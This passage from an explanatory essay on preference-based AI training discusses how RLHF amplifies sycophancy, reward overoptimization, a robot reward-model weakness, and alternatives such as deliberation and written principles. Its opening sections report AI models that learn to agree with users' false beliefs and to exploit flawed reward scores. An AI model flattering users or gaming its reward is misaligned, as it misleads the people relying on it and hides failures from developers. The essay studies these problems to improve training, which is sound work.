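Gentle training makes the AI slightly more honest. Stronger training on the same scores makes it agree with almost every false belief, because it learns to produce the few charming replies that score 4. A developer who tested only the gently trained version would have no warning of this.

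*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the general result that training makes a behavior more common when it is overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies, and a few extreme scores can reverse the direction that the averages suggest. In the paper's experiments, such differences in reward were common and changed the AI's behavior in every setup tested. The paper also shows that training can only amplify a bias already in the reward model's scores, which is a good reason to improve the questions that raters answer.

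One proposal is to lower the reward for replies that agree with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from making such replies more common. This should work when someone can establish that the belief is false. It is less useful for a user's account of a quarrel, where nobody knows who was right.

The problem also occurs outside chatbots. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots trained with a reward model that judges images of their work. The reward model was good overall at telling success from failure, which hid a weakness in certain cases. Training with it could raise the robots' success rate while also causing more mistakes involving the wrong object, which the success rate alone would not reveal.

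Random errors in ratings can also mislead training, even if raters share no bias. Some replies get high scores by luck, and the AI learns to produce more like them. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues measured this by using one AI model to stand in for people's true preferences. As training moved another AI further from its original behavior, the quality of its replies, as scored by the stand-in, rose at first and then leveled off or fell.

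Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how this depends on the amount of data. The largest improvement that training can achieve is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons that people have made and K measures how far the AI has moved from its original behavior. Once K is larger than log M, moving further brings no more benefit and risks making replies worse. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. But log M grows very slowly. In the simplest case, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about a fifth.

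This is probably optimistic for real raters. Aouad and colleagues also used an AI model in place of people and treated its preferences as correct, so their data had none of the shared bias that more comparisons can't remove. Training directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem either. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of such methods, direct preference optimization shows the same rise and fall.

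Arrow and colleagues dealt with doubtful survey answers by choosing whichever option gave the lower value. Developers can do something similar by reducing the reward for replies whose scores are uncertain. This protects against unfamiliar replies that score well by luck, but not against a bias that raters share, because the scores it distorts may have little uncertainty. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a reward looks accurate on the training data, yet training on it lowers the share of replies that people would accept.

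Developers therefore need to ask people again after training, this time about the trained AI's replies. The answers should come from people whose ratings weren't used in training, and developers shouldn't train on these answers if they want to keep using them as a check. New raters may share the original raters' bias, so some of the checks should use experts or known facts. Neither set of survey guidelines needed this step, because a coast doesn't change in response to survey answers.

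### Asking for more than a preference

Even if developers ask better questions, the preferences they collect may be hasty or selfish. They could instead ask people to deliberate first, write down principles, or describe what a good assistant would do.

Deliberation gives people time to learn the facts and hear objections before they answer. It could help with constructed preferences, since people who will work out a view on the spot might as well do it carefully. Survey evidence is mixed. Johnston and colleagues note that later answers in a series of questions may be better because people have learned about the subject, or worse because they are tired and taking shortcuts. Critics of focus groups also point out that members influence one another, so ten groups of ten people may provide much less information than 100 separate opinions.

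Deliberation also takes a lot of time. If 100 people spend an eight-hour day on a few rules, that is 800 hours, enough for 48,000 one-minute ratings. And people who have spent a day on AI policy no longer think like the public they were chosen to represent, which is the "quasi-expert" problem again. These drawbacks are acceptable for a handful of contested rules that affect millions of people, but not for routine training data. To find out whether deliberation helps, a company could have a random half of participants deliberate, then check a month later whether their answers hold up better than the other half's when the question is reworded.

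Written principles take less work to apply once people have agreed on them. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticizes its own replies, revises them to follow a list of principles, and then trains on the revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a political advantage in this, because people can debate a principle without negotiating every detail of training. People can also read a principle and object to it, which is harder to do with thousands of individual choices.

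The Collective Constitutional AI experiment doesn't show whether principles work better than ratings, because both of its models used written principles. Principles can also conflict, and someone has to decide which takes priority. Training on principles still carries the risk of training on a flawed score, since a model that grades replies for "supportiveness" can reward flattery.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and stop treating preferences as the goal. They think an AI should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. A self-driving car, for instance, should follow the rules of the road whatever its passenger wants. In their view, much of RLHF already works this way implicitly. Raters usually judge how well a reply follows instructions or avoids harm, rather than reporting what they want for themselves, so their choices are evidence about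 those standards.

They illustrate the difference with copyright. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy, but don't settle whether the AI should write the stories. A standard that everyone could accept might let the copyright holders refuse, even though they are a small minority.

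Their description of a good assistant also covers several cases where preferences are a poor guide. A good assistant doesn't pretend to be certain about what someone wants, and when a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options instead of choosing for them. It puts a person's deeper values ahead of a passing request, and it doesn't help one person harm another. A developer could act on this by asking raters which reply a good doctor or financial adviser would give, instead of which one they prefer. Asking half of the raters each question would show whether the change affects their picks.

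One objection is that people may never agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that norms are easier to agree on than a ranking of every possible outcome, and that people can use different systems when the effects on others are small. They also suggest that an AI could follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. This last suggestion is the weakest because somebody has to guess what people would agree to, and a company that makes the guess may end up with standards that suit itself. The proposal rests on argument rather than on experiments comparing it with ordinary training.

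They accept that preferences are good enough for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people know how they want to weigh time against comfort. This suggests that the source of evidence should depend on the question.

| What the developer wants to know | Where to start | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Is this code, calculation or fact correct? | Tests, records and experts | Errors that appear later |
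| Which reply is clearer? | Raters' picks | Repeated and reworded questions |
| What does this user want from a trip or a tone of voice? | The user's own instructions | What the user keeps or changes |
| Did the advice help? | The user's rating after acting on it | Outcomes, where anyone can observe them |
| How much worse is one harm than another? | Expert weights and reference cases | A scope test |
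| What may an AI do for a user at other people's expense? | A vote by a random sample after deliberation, with the costs stated | A second sample and different wording |
| How should an AI act as a doctor or adviser? | Written standards for that role | Cases where the standards conflict |

One request can involve several of these questions. When a user asks for comments on a business plan, an expert or a spreadsheet can show whether the plan has a fatal flaw, and the user can say whether they want to hear about it gently. But whether the AI should mention the flaw to someone who asked only for encouragement depends on what a good adviser owes a client, which we can't learn by counting how many users clicked on the praise.
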